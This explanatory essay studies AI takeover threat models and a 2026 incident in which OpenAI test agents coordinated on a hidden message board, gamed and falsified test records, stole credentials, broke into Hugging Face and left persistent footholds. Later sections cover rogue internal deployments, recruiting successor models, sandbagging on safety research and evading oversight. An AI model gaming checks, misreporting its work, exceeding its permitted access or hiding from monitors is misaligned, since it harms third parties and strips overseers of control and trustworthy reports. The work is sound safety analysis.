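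The size of the danger depends heavily on how quickly people find and close unauthorised accounts. If the company in the example did so within a week for each account, only about 70 would be open at a time. The company could also reward agents for reporting these accounts, since an agent that cares only about today's score has no reason to keep another agent's secret. Agents with a shared long-term goal might refuse to inform on one another, or report only the accounts they could spare.

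Current models seem closer to the myopic kind. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research doubts that the models in recent incidents had long-term schemes and thinks they are mostly trying to please graders. But Schoen warns that a model with a long-term objective could behave the same way. Someone who finds 900 open accounts may be unable to tell whether one belongs to an agent that intends to come back.

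### Three thought experiments

Suppose an AI agent's only aim is to copy itself whenever it can, and it has no goal for how many copies will exist next year. Its descendants would spread to whatever hardware they could reach, and they might return after every takedown. They could be a serious expense for decades. But the agent would have no reason to spend a month taking over a power station if it could spend that month making copies.

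Selection might still favour descendants that were better at hiding or stealing, as long as each small improvement helped by itself. A slightly better hiding place is useful straight away, but an unfinished coup is likely to get everyone involved caught. Selection therefore seems unlikely to produce a takeover that requires many risky steps before any of them brings a benefit.

If the agent instead wanted as many copies as possible to exist in the long run, it would have a stable long-term goal and much the same reasons to seek power as Omohundro's chess robot. People who worry about replicators sometimes seem to have this kind of agent in mind while describing one without such a goal.

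A thousand copies of an AI could have a thousand different aims. One might aim to make money, another to finish a proof, and a third to run an online shop. They would compete for the same machines, and some would betray the others for a fee. But most would benefit from a few of the same changes, such as weaker identity checks at hosting firms.

Even a slight common interest could matter. Suppose that 1,000 copies each push equally hard for or against some change. If they choose sides at random, most of the pushes cancel out, typically leaving a net push equal to that of about 32 copies. If 60% favour the change, the net push equals that of 200 copies. Shared motives from training or a shared need for computing power could easily produce such a majority.

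These copies could weaken people's control without working together. They might even leave people powerless, as Carlsmith's phrase "in aggregate" allows, especially if people had already put such AIs in charge of important work. It is harder to see how a thousand escaped copies running on rented servers would achieve that. They may agree about identity checks but still fight over who controls the electricity grid. A lasting bargain between them would require at least some of them to keep their aims long enough to honour it.

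One copy with a stable goal could keep a thousand drifting copies on task. If each ordinary copy has a 10% chance per day of losing track of the task, only about 4% are still working on it after 30 days. But if the steady copy rewrites the shared instructions every morning and the others follow them, about 90% will be on task at the end of any day, for as long as the steady copy survives. Many human organisations run like this, with a few people who care about the purpose and a changing staff who mostly follow instructions.

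This is the most worrying of the three cases, because it lets unreliable agents carry out a long plan. But the plan depends on the steady copy. If people remove it, fewer than half of the others will still be on task a week later. Copies that follow whatever instructions they find would presumably follow a defender's too. The steady copy could protect itself by making exact copies with the same prompt, but then more than one agent would soon have a stable goal.

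This suggests that the more severe the outcome, the more it depends on stable goals. The entry in the table below for seizure of power by escaped copies is the most open to dispute, since selection or a swarm might conceivably lead to that outcome without anyone aiming for it. But even in the story about an agent that filled a server with its own copies, one of them had to become a long-term planner before the story could end in AI control.

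| Outcome | Goal stability it needs | What could keep it going |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance, such as spam or stolen computing time | None | Inertia, old notes, or an owner who profits |
| Lasting harm from a population that returns after takedowns | No stable final goal, but the same behaviour has to keep recurring | A motive from training, an inherited instruction, selection, or human help |
| Seizure of power by escaped copies | At least one agent, lineage or person that pursues control for as long as it takes, though most copies can drift | A steady copy that directs the others, or a person who does |
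| Gradual loss of power to AIs that people already rely on | No common goal, but a tendency that many of the AIs share | Competition, dependence, and similar motives across many copies |

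## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. As far as anyone has found, they were trying to pass the test. They continued the break-in for days, across many separate runs, and handed work to one another without permission. The incident is the closest thing so far to a real-world test of whether agents with no known goal beyond their tasks will follow through on such an act.

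Most of the public evidence comes from two reports published on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical account of the intrusion. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is an outside account based on six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist.

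### A message board that came back

OpenAI trains and tests its agents on isolated virtual computers, often without internet access. At the time, the agents could install software from an internal package server that they all shared, so one agent could read what another had left there.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't get, and left a note on the server asking for it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began adding their own. OpenAI had given them a shared login, so they didn't have to break into anything to do this. Two weeks later, agents were reaching the internet through the server, partly by using information from the notes.

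In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and going online. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights on the server and created their own accounts. A security alert the next day led staff to the board, but they advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company overlooked or failed to act on several such warning signs.

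Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use brought the server down. OpenAI took it offline and had a rebuilt one running early on 6 July. The rebuild wiped the message board only as a side effect, because the people leading the response didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating.

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the following afternoon, agents were leaving messages on the new server. This was about two and a half days after the server came online, and less than a day after the start of the earliest new run that Wijk and colleagues studied.

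The old notes were gone, so they can't have guided the agents. The agent that started the main new board didn't know about a smaller one that other agents had set up a few hours earlier. OpenAI points to training instead. The model behind most of the activity had trained while the old board existed, and in one of the training runs that contributed to the model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. OpenAI thinks that the behaviour began with an official tool for teamwork and that agents then learned to improvise when they didn't have it.

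So the wipe deleted everything the agents had written but didn't remove their tendency to write it, which was in the weights. It also left in place the conditions that brought out this tendency, namely a shared server and tasks the agents couldn't do.

### Why the agents wanted to cheat

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a particular flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

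Some of the tasks are impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, the test's creators estimate that nobody could retrieve the flag in the intended way from 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

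Within hours of the main board's creation, agents had worked out a general way to produce the flag for any task without exploiting anything. They could have submitted it and stopped, but some had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would check the record of an agent's work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They called an agent "poisoned" if its record already contained such a flag.

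They were wrong, because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that none of the later effort improved the agents' scores. A mistaken belief about how the test would be graded led the agents to do several days of work, including the attack on another company.

Because of this belief, the agents looked for ways to make a cheat look legitimate. Some tried to replace the programs they had to attack with easier versions. Others tried to interfere with the scoring or falsify the record of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which an agent had successfully faked part of the record, though only in small experiments.

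The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same project. Agents were looking there for records of earlier attempts or other clues to how the scorer worked.

### How the work passed from agent to agent

The main board began when an agent spent hours on its task, decided that the task was impossible, and posted a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and the board held more than 70,000 messages and files.

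About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget, so it could do far more work before its run ended. The founder reasoned that the new agent could take over the research, and posted a dossier of its findings and unfinished projects. The new agent read the dossier, thanked the founder and skipped a check that the founder had already done.

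The successor was unusually likely to carry on the founder's project because it was stuck on the same task. The dossier was useful to it even if it had no loyalty to the founder or interest in the group's future.

The successor then sent other agents hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the successor.

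But the Hugging Face attack didn't depend on this manager. The founder had noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face on 9 July and asked the board whether anyone had a login. The next day, another agent found and shared working credentials that people had accidentally exposed online. Early on 11 July, the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to reveal private data, and hundreds of other agents stopped their own work to join in. That afternoon, a third agent gained the ability to run its own commands on the servers and became one of the attack's main coordinators.

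One agent had the idea, another found a way in, and a third organised the attack. Each could build on what the others had posted, so no single agent had to carry out the whole project.

Some of the group's experiments required an agent to give up its own chance of passing. For instance, an agent had to break its own target to find out whether a broken target would come back in an easier form. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left and pressured them. One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off. A recruiter replied that the agent was already poisoned, so it had nothing to lose, and that the result would "save" hundreds of others. The agent decided to keep its promise, but it isn't clear whether it did.

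Another agent volunteered to try to force its virtual computer to restart. It never reported back, and within ten minutes others were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment. Several agents left scripts that would send information about the scorer to the board after their runs ended. As one of them noted, they would never see the results.

Most of the agents that made these sacrifices thought they had little to lose, because they believed they were poisoned and expected to fail anyway. But some agents with a lot of budget left also took part. Wijk and colleagues noticed hardly any free-riding and found many agents that helped others without expecting anything in return. The agents had short-lived individual tasks, and they cooperated more than their separate scores gave them reason to. The research model's training in teamwork may explain this, and some agents may have treated requests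 on the board as instructions.

The agents coordinated poorly. They overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. By 13 July, the agents were confusing one another's identities often enough that some began signing their messages cryptographically.

### What the agents said they wanted

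Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. The model recorded every motive it found, so most agents appear in several rows.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Wider access to shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
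| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels in detail, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the general picture.

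The 66 agents interested in wider access matter most to the argument about intermediate aims. Credentials and infrastructure would help with nearly any form of cheating, so an agent could want them before it had a clear plan for using them. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were pursuing whatever might make the group more capable. A narrow task had led to a broad interest in resources within a few days.

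Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then added that its task was impossible and its peers were already attacking, so it should continue. OpenAI describes another agent that paused because it thought it shouldn't damage real infrastructure, then carried on after a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

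A few agents, however, refused to take part at all. Another kept its stolen access but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. An agent with access to someone's email account asked the board whether it could write to a dataset's owner. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first obeyed. So an objection could change the group's behaviour, at least when an agent posted it where others would see it.

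Telling a person was much rarer. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that three to six agents considered it and none did it. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. Agents also had nothing to gain in this test by telling anyone.

### What brought it to an end

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the coordinators, stopped running at once. By early that day, all 11 agents that the investigators' analysis had ranked as most important to the attack had stopped. Nobody has publicly explained why. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process ended the runs, because the agents hadn't been discussing any moment when many of their budgets would run out together. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until eight days later, so it can't have stopped them to end the attack.

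Activity on the board fell sharply. The investigators think this was partly because the coordinators had gone and partly because the attack had revealed so little about the scorer. But the intrusion continued. OpenAI lists further thefts of credentials and data on 12 July, and agents downloaded some of Hugging Face's private source code shortly after midnight on 13 July.

Hugging Face locked the agents out later on the 13th. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the intrusion but didn't at first know which model was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data.

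Some agents responded passively to the lockout. One assumed the service was down and decided to wait. Another told the board that its stolen credential no longer worked. Others had already gone back to OpenAI's package server, where they regained administrator rights the same morning.

Wijk and colleagues report that a later set of agents rediscovered the board after 13 July and copied the first group's method of signing messages. The researchers didn't investigate further because this activity fell outside the agreed dates. About 700 of the nearly 5,900 files they identified on the board date from after 13 July.

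On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. The foothold had outlasted the agents that created it. The new agents didn't need to share the earlier agents' weights or know anything about their plans, because the keys worked for anyone who found them.

OpenAI's alarm went off at 12:03 UTC that day, after agents used their access in an unusual way. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. Over the following hours, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 parts of the package server that agents had used for messages. On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared credentials and realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

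By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down every job that used the research model's family, but six days later it found one more version still running. OpenAI owned the machines and could cut off the agents at any time, but still needed ten days from the alarm to find everything. Faster detection would have helped more than any other measure. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

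### No known attempt to escape

Neither report describes the agents trying to copy their weights or set up copies of themselves that would keep running after the test. The agents had opportunities to prepare for this, because they had internet access, stolen logins, a storage account at another company, and control of a workspace that somebody had rented from the cloud company Modal. They used all of these to try to cheat.

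The scripts that reported on the scorer outlasted the agents that wrote them. Agents also installed a small program on Hugging Face's machines that regularly fetched new commands from the agents. But a script that reports back is very different from an agent that continues to act, and the agents used both tools to look for information about the test.

The self-sacrifice is also evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation. One agent with a very large budget hesitated before ending its run early, but it was worried about losing its chance to pass. It went ahead after deciding that chance was already close to zero.

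The lack of any reported escape attempt is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the investigators weren't looking for one. Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, and they ran 12 searches across the full set of transcripts. None of the questions or searches concerned copying weights. They also didn't cover what the agents would have done in other circumstances, or the days after 13 July, when agents gained their deepest access to OpenAI's own systems. If the weights were out of the agents' reach, the lack of an attempt is also little evidence of what they would have done with a better opportunity.

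The transcripts cover a bit more than 90% of the board's activity from 7 to 13 July, but many have gaps, and some contain material the agents faked. They were also far too long for the three investigators to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and the investigators can't rule out that it misled them. They also couldn't run the research model themselves, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report.

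The timeline and the numbers of agents are still fairly reliable, because they are based on messages that the investigators could trace to the agents that wrote them. The findings about motives, and about how seldom agents tried to deceive people, depend much more on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement.

### Whether the agents "went rogue"

Much of the early argument was about the word "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejects it, saying the AI did what people had asked and found a way to cheat. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, says the behaviour was rogue in the sense that it went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but that this doesn't mean the AI had developed malicious goals of its own.

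Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* quotes other critics of the word "rogue". Oli Buckley, another professor of cybersecurity, compares the AI to a dog sent to fetch a ball by someone who left the garden gate open. If the easiest ball to find is in the park, the dog will go there. Daniel Hulme, who runs an AI safety company, objects that models have no intent and only the people who train them do.

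Both articles appeared before the August reports, which support the critics' view of the agents' motive. Almost every agent in the sample of 100 sought information about the scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. But the dog comparison now looks too kind to the agents. A dog doesn't know the park is off limits, whereas the test's instructions ruled out other methods and many agents wrote that they were breaking the rules.

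Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, objects to the Dwarkesh Podcast's description of three secret AI civilisations at OpenAI, each arising after the previous one was wiped out. Newport replies that these agents are just language models run in a loop, and that after thousands of steps the original aim is likely to get garbled, as in a game of telephone. On this view, the companies that run such loops unsupervised and connect them to powerful tools are at fault.

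Newport first described the swarm as a standard way of dividing a large job into smaller ones. On 1 September, after reading METR's account, Newport added a correction saying that OpenAI had apparently been running hundreds of independent agents. Their independence makes the cooperation more surprising, although the research model's training in teamwork makes it less so.

Errors accumulating as in a game of telephone explain only part of what happened. The agents' aim did change from solving the task to cheating on it. But hundreds of them then worked for days on deceiving the same scorer, which is more consistent than one would expect from accumulating errors alone.

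Newport also warns that a model's written reasoning may not show what produced its actions, and may echo science fiction from its training data. This is a good reason to be careful with the agents' remarks about altruism and the "collective". It is less of a problem for their belief that the scorer was stricter than it was, because their actions fit that belief so well. They already had the flags, yet they spent days learning how to falsify records that nobody was going to check. Treating them as if they held that belief explains this, whether or not they believed anything in a deeper sense.

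Nobody seriously defends the containment. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist quoted by Scientific American, considers the test normal but thinks OpenAI should have cut the test environment off from the outside world. The setting also mattered a great deal, since OpenAI later found that its agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test when they ran with the instructions and software that its customers get. But poor containment explains how the agents got out better than why they carried on afterwards, and Hobbhahn's distinction allows for both. The agents' conduct was rogue in his first sense, but there is no good evidence that it was rogue in the second.

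### How far a goal that ends with the task can go

OpenAI had given many of its agents impossible tasks, which end only when the agent gives up or runs out of budget. These agents rarely gave up, so even a goal limited to the task could last as long as the run, which for some of them was several days. People usually expect a myopic agent to stop when it finishes its task, like Gallow's imaginary AI once it has delivered the milk, but these agents had tasks they couldn't finish.

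The effort outlasted individual runs because other agents always had the same problem. They came from the same model or a similar one, often had equally hopeless tasks, and could read what earlier agents had written. None of them had to care what happened after its own test. Some of what they left behind was useful even to agents on a different model. This resembles Redwood Research's argument that swarms of myopic agents could create conditions that help other agents.

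The agents found footholds, but OpenAI started every one of them, gave it a reason to cheat, and paid for its computing power. The board grew quickly on 10 and 11 July partly because OpenAI had launched new batches of agents, and activity dropped when many of the runs ended. A copy on a rented server would have to pay for its own computing power and start its own replacements, and nobody would be launching more agents with the same impossible task to join it.

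The incident therefore shows that agents can sustain an unauthorised effort for about 11 days without any known goal beyond their tasks, as long as someone keeps starting new agents that have a reason to join. An escaped copy would have to arrange for such agents to be started, but AI companies already start them every day.

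## From a foothold inside an AI company to control of its successors

An AI might gain a great deal of power without ever escaping the company that developed it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face never had to pay for a server, and an AI that stayed inside its developer could likewise keep using the developer's chips and electricity for as long as nobody noticed. It would also be close to the systems that train the next model.

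### Staying compared with escaping

| What the AI has to do | After escaping | Inside its developer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its access | Renew rentals or hold on to hijacked machines | Keep logins that work and pass for ordinary use |
| Get computing power | Rent it or break in | Start jobs on machines the company already runs |
| Pay for it | Earn or steal money every month | Nothing, unless somebody questions the bill |
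| Survive discovery | Evade many owners and police forces, none of which sees everything | Evade one owner, which has all the records and can switch everything off |
| Grow | Make copies, and wait for somebody to publish or leak a better model | Make use of the new agents and models that the company produces anyway |
| Gain power over people | Start from hiding, with no official role | Start with work that people have already handed over |

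Staying inside the company saves an AI a lot of money. If a copy costs $1 an hour to run, a thousand escaped copies need about $8.8 million a year. In the spring of 2026, agents were bad at earning money. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of the four runs.

An agent that stays inside the company may also not need to steal its own weights. As of May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve any access to the weights, which is a serious obstacle to self-exfiltration. This rule is probably a smaller obstacle to an agent that uses an employee's ordinary tools to start more copies of itself, because the company's own systems load the weights.

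The drawback for the AI is that the developer controls every machine the rogue deployment runs on, so a developer that discovers it can in principle stop every copy at once. The developer might hesitate, because stopping everything would also halt its own research.

An AI could also work from inside and outside the company at once. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra suggests that agents unable to get their own weights out might set up openly available models elsewhere and tell them to help the group inside. Those helpers would survive a shutdown at the company, though they would be less capable. Cotra still worries most about the group inside, because it has a huge number of chips within reach and can benefit from each new model as soon as it is trained.

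### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined whether agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's unedited reasoning, and shared private information about how it used and supervised AI.

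The motive it found was mundane. Agents often have to finish a hard task before their computing budget runs out, and training has rewarded them for appearing to succeed. On one difficult programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. In another case, according to 80,000 Hours, the model had to use an older model through an account that had no credit left. It noticed that the scorer would check only the results, so it used a free model it found online instead. An agent that reasons this way might well take extra chips if it could get them.

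Agents had the opportunity largely because employees, for convenience, often let them use all of the employees' permissions. An agent could therefore do much of what a research scientist at the company could do. Agents' means were more uneven. They could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

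Agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they couldn't have hidden a sizeable one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic estimated that if a Claude model worked against the company, Anthropic would catch it within days, or at most weeks, and could undo most of the damage.

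METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The misconduct it found served the agents' current tasks. Agents could still have goals that persist from one session to the next, but such goals aren't needed to explain this misconduct. If an agent started a deployment to get more computing power for a task, the deployment could lose its purpose when the task ended.

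The assessment was a pilot, and the companies had a good deal of say over it. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and they could redact their own information. METR also admits that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant to the main conclusions. METR nevertheless expected agents to be able to run substantially more robust deployments within months.

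### What Cotra predicted

Cotra, who helped lead that assessment, became much more worried after investigating the Hugging Face attack. In a personal post in late August, she wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" relative to cases from six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test so that it passed. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) helped spread the remark.

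The 50% is Cotra's rough judgement of how far agents had moved from ordinary cheating towards the conduct a takeover would require, not a probability. Cotra considered the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-lasting their aims were, and how much they deceived. The remaining half could be much harder to cover than the first.

Her narrower forecast was that within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents would probably be able to maintain a covert rogue deployment inside an AI company. After readers asked how a takeover could happen so soon, she expanded the post on 30 August to explain that the deployment was only the first stage. She told Patel that the forecast would hold unless companies dramatically improved their security.

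In later stages, the deployment weakens the company's oversight and recruits newer models. The company hands more and more of its work to AI, and governments come to depend on the results. Eventually the rogue group controls the company's models and can use them to seize power.

### From cheating to a hidden deployment

Cotra's scenario starts with agents like those at OpenAI in July, which had impossible tasks and limited budgets. They couldn't launch more agents. Cotra thinks that if one of them had found an easy way to do so, it would probably have posted the method on the message board. The group could then have started a colony of agents whose only job was to help it cheat, and no person would have known the colony existed.

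A myopic agent has a good reason to do this, because the helpers might improve its score before its run ends. The helpers get their aim from the agent's instructions, which still apply after the agent stops running. So a colony could keep working for a test that the company finished weeks ago, unless its agents noticed that nobody still needed the work.

Patel thinks agents may already have had enough access. In the week Cotra studied, they apparently lacked the necessary permissions, but between 13 and 19 July agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. On Hugging Face's machines, agents had also set up a self-restarting group of processes across 11 nodes, and Hugging Face had to rebuild a core cluster. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes Patel as saying the public evidence is consistent with a lasting deployment inside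 OpenAI, though Patel doubts there was one.

80,000 Hours reports that the gaps METR's researcher found at Anthropic in the spring were enough to hide roughly one copy of a leading model. A colony of 100 to 10,000 rogue agents, the size Cotra imagines, would need either much deeper access or a company so large and busy that it overlooked them.

### Weakening oversight

The July agents falsified records to fool an automated scorer, and Cotra says they hardly thought about people. She suspects that if the paper they had read about their test had described human reviewers instead of automated checks, they might have put as much effort into deceiving people.

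That is a plausible guess, but Cotra and her colleagues couldn't test it, because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model. It also isn't clear that agents good at fooling a program would be equally good at fooling people who could ask questions and change the rules.

Models can weaken oversight without trying to protect a rogue deployment. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes an experiment in which OpenAI presented otherwise matched coding tasks as either AI capabilities work or safety research. GPT-6 Astra met about 16% of the hidden scoring criteria on the capabilities tasks but only 10% on the safety tasks. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. The model may have found the safety tasks suspicious and been reluctant to refuse openly.

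If every copy does this, safety research slows down even though the copies have no common plan. But a general reluctance to help with safety research wouldn't keep a particular deployment hidden. For that, some agent has to know about the deployment and keep protecting it, or at least leave a note that leads the next agent to protect it.

### Drawing in the next model

Cotra says companies now train new models every few weeks. Rogue agents could contact each new model and tell it how to join them, which she describes as bringing it into the swarm. With deeper access to the company's systems, they could also tamper with a new model's training data to make it loyal from the start, though this would be much harder.

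Recruitment works if each new model tends to do what other agents ask, even if it has no loyalty to them. The July incident offers some evidence of this. Agents running on a different model found the earlier message board. Cotra says they then replaced the programs in the test with easier ones, which the first group had tried and failed to do. They didn't have to inherit the first group's goals, because they could use the same trick. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists unauthorised requests from other agents among the things the company now tests its models for.

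But each attempt at recruitment is also a chance for somebody to find out. Suppose that a new model arrives every four weeks and has a 5% chance of telling a person about the approach. The chance that none of the 13 models in a year tells anyone is

0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51

The 5% figure is invented, and copies of one model may all stay silent for the same reason. Patel attributes the July agents' silence partly to their similarity, and suggests that models with separate origins would be more likely to reveal a conspiracy. Cotra is less hopeful about using open models as monitors, because she expects them to be much less capable than the models they would monitor.

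Tampering with training depends more than any other step in the argument on one model passing its goal to another. The rogue agents would have to want their successors to share a goal, agree on what it was, and know how to instil it. Salib's argument about self-improvement applies here, since an AI that can't read its own values will struggle to reproduce them in a more capable system. Agents that began by cheating on a test might not even have a definite goal to pass on.

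The company could accidentally make it easier for rogue agents to recruit its new models. If its training keeps rewarding success by any means, each new model will tend to look for shortcuts and may have its own reasons to cooperate with a group that offers them. Cotra therefore wants companies to remove training tasks that reward cheating, rather than only penalise the cheating they notice. This would make recruitment harder even if the company never found the rogue agents.

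A few bad agents could still matter if they got access to training. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) asks whether most of the danger comes from AIs that consistently have large-scale unintended goals or from AIs that have them only rarely. Owen Cotton-Barratt replies that the first kind accounts for most of the danger, but that rare lapses make people significantly more likely to end up with AIs of that kind. In Cotra's scenario, for example, an ordinary model that misbehaves once could help produce a successor that misbehaves all the time.

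### Handing over the work

Companies are already handing over much of their research to AI because it makes them faster. METR found in November that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. One critic of Anthropic counts it as a failing that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers this ordinary business, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

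People hand over the work for their own reasons, so this stage doesn't require the AI to have any goals. Handing it over also doesn't by itself put a rogue group in charge, because a company could rely on a million honest agents and still find ten dishonest ones. Cotra worries that nobody would have time to look properly. Agents already make so many odd mistakes that a sabotaged analysis might look like another mistake, and people increasingly use other agents to check the work.

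Governments and armed forces might come to depend on AI in a similar way. Cotra expects countries to need AI strategists and AI-controlled drones to keep up with their rivals, and later to need robots that can build things around the clock. A group that controlled the models running these systems wouldn't need its own army.

Models that cheat in every generation could cause terrible accidents in an army that relied on them, but they would have no common reason to seize a country. Cotra argues that a rogue colony could acquire such a reason as it evolved. Agents that recruited new models and kept the colony running would shape their successors, so an effort to cheat on a test could become an effort to perpetuate the colony.

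Selection could plausibly get that far without any agent planning it, but probably not as far as overthrowing a government. However, a colony that was trying to survive and understood that people might shut it down could have a reason to disarm them first. By then it would have a stable goal, which it would have to keep while newer models replaced its members.

### The main objections

Cotra didn't predict a takeover by February, and her route relies on people giving AI systems physical power later. One reader of her post went through possible routes to physical power, such as a robot coup, biological weapons or control of nuclear weapons, and thought that most wouldn't be available within six months. This is a good objection to a takeover by February, but not to Cotra's slower route. The slower route does give people longer to find the rogue group. Cotra accepts that the delay would help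 people, but isn't convinced that a group would get caught just because it had to wait twice as long.

Another reader asked why OpenAI hadn't run its tests on machines with no connection to the internet or to one another. That seems to be what it should have done for the July test. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* agrees that known methods would have prevented the attack, but argues that controlling agents isn't a solved problem and will take continued investment as they become more capable. Isolation is also much less practical for agents that do a company's everyday research, since they are useful largely because they can reach its code, data and chips.

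The strongest objection is probably that companies can react. They own the machines, and METR found in the spring that a determined company could have shut down any rogue deployment its agents were able to start. Cotra replies that the July agents weren't trying hard to hide from people, and that later ones may be harder to notice. She also points out that she could easily have missed a deliberate deception in her own investigation, which relied on GPT-5.6 Sol. Both points suggest that detection would be slower, but they don't show that a company would fail to regain control once it knew.

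Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face incident acted of their own volition, and urges people to examine the actual pathways to disaster. This criticism doesn't undermine the early stages of Cotra's pathway, which don't depend on what agents want in any deep sense, since an agent can start helpers to finish a task it was given. The criticism is stronger against the later stages, where the group has to pursue power that doesn't help with the task.

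Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, identifies almost the same gap but draws a much more alarming conclusion. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) say in the introduction to Christiano's lectures that the incident followed nearly the same course as a takeover attempt would. They say the main differences were that the agents didn't see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

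Christiano thinks these could appear soon. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning of severe risk within the next 6 to 12 months. It also quotes Patel's summary that there is a one-in-three chance of an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. That estimate depends mostly on how fast AI improves. A superintelligence might not need to spend months building up a hidden deployment.

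### The forecast since August

METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety claims suggest that the forecast was reasonable, but don't settle whether it was. In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They also weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

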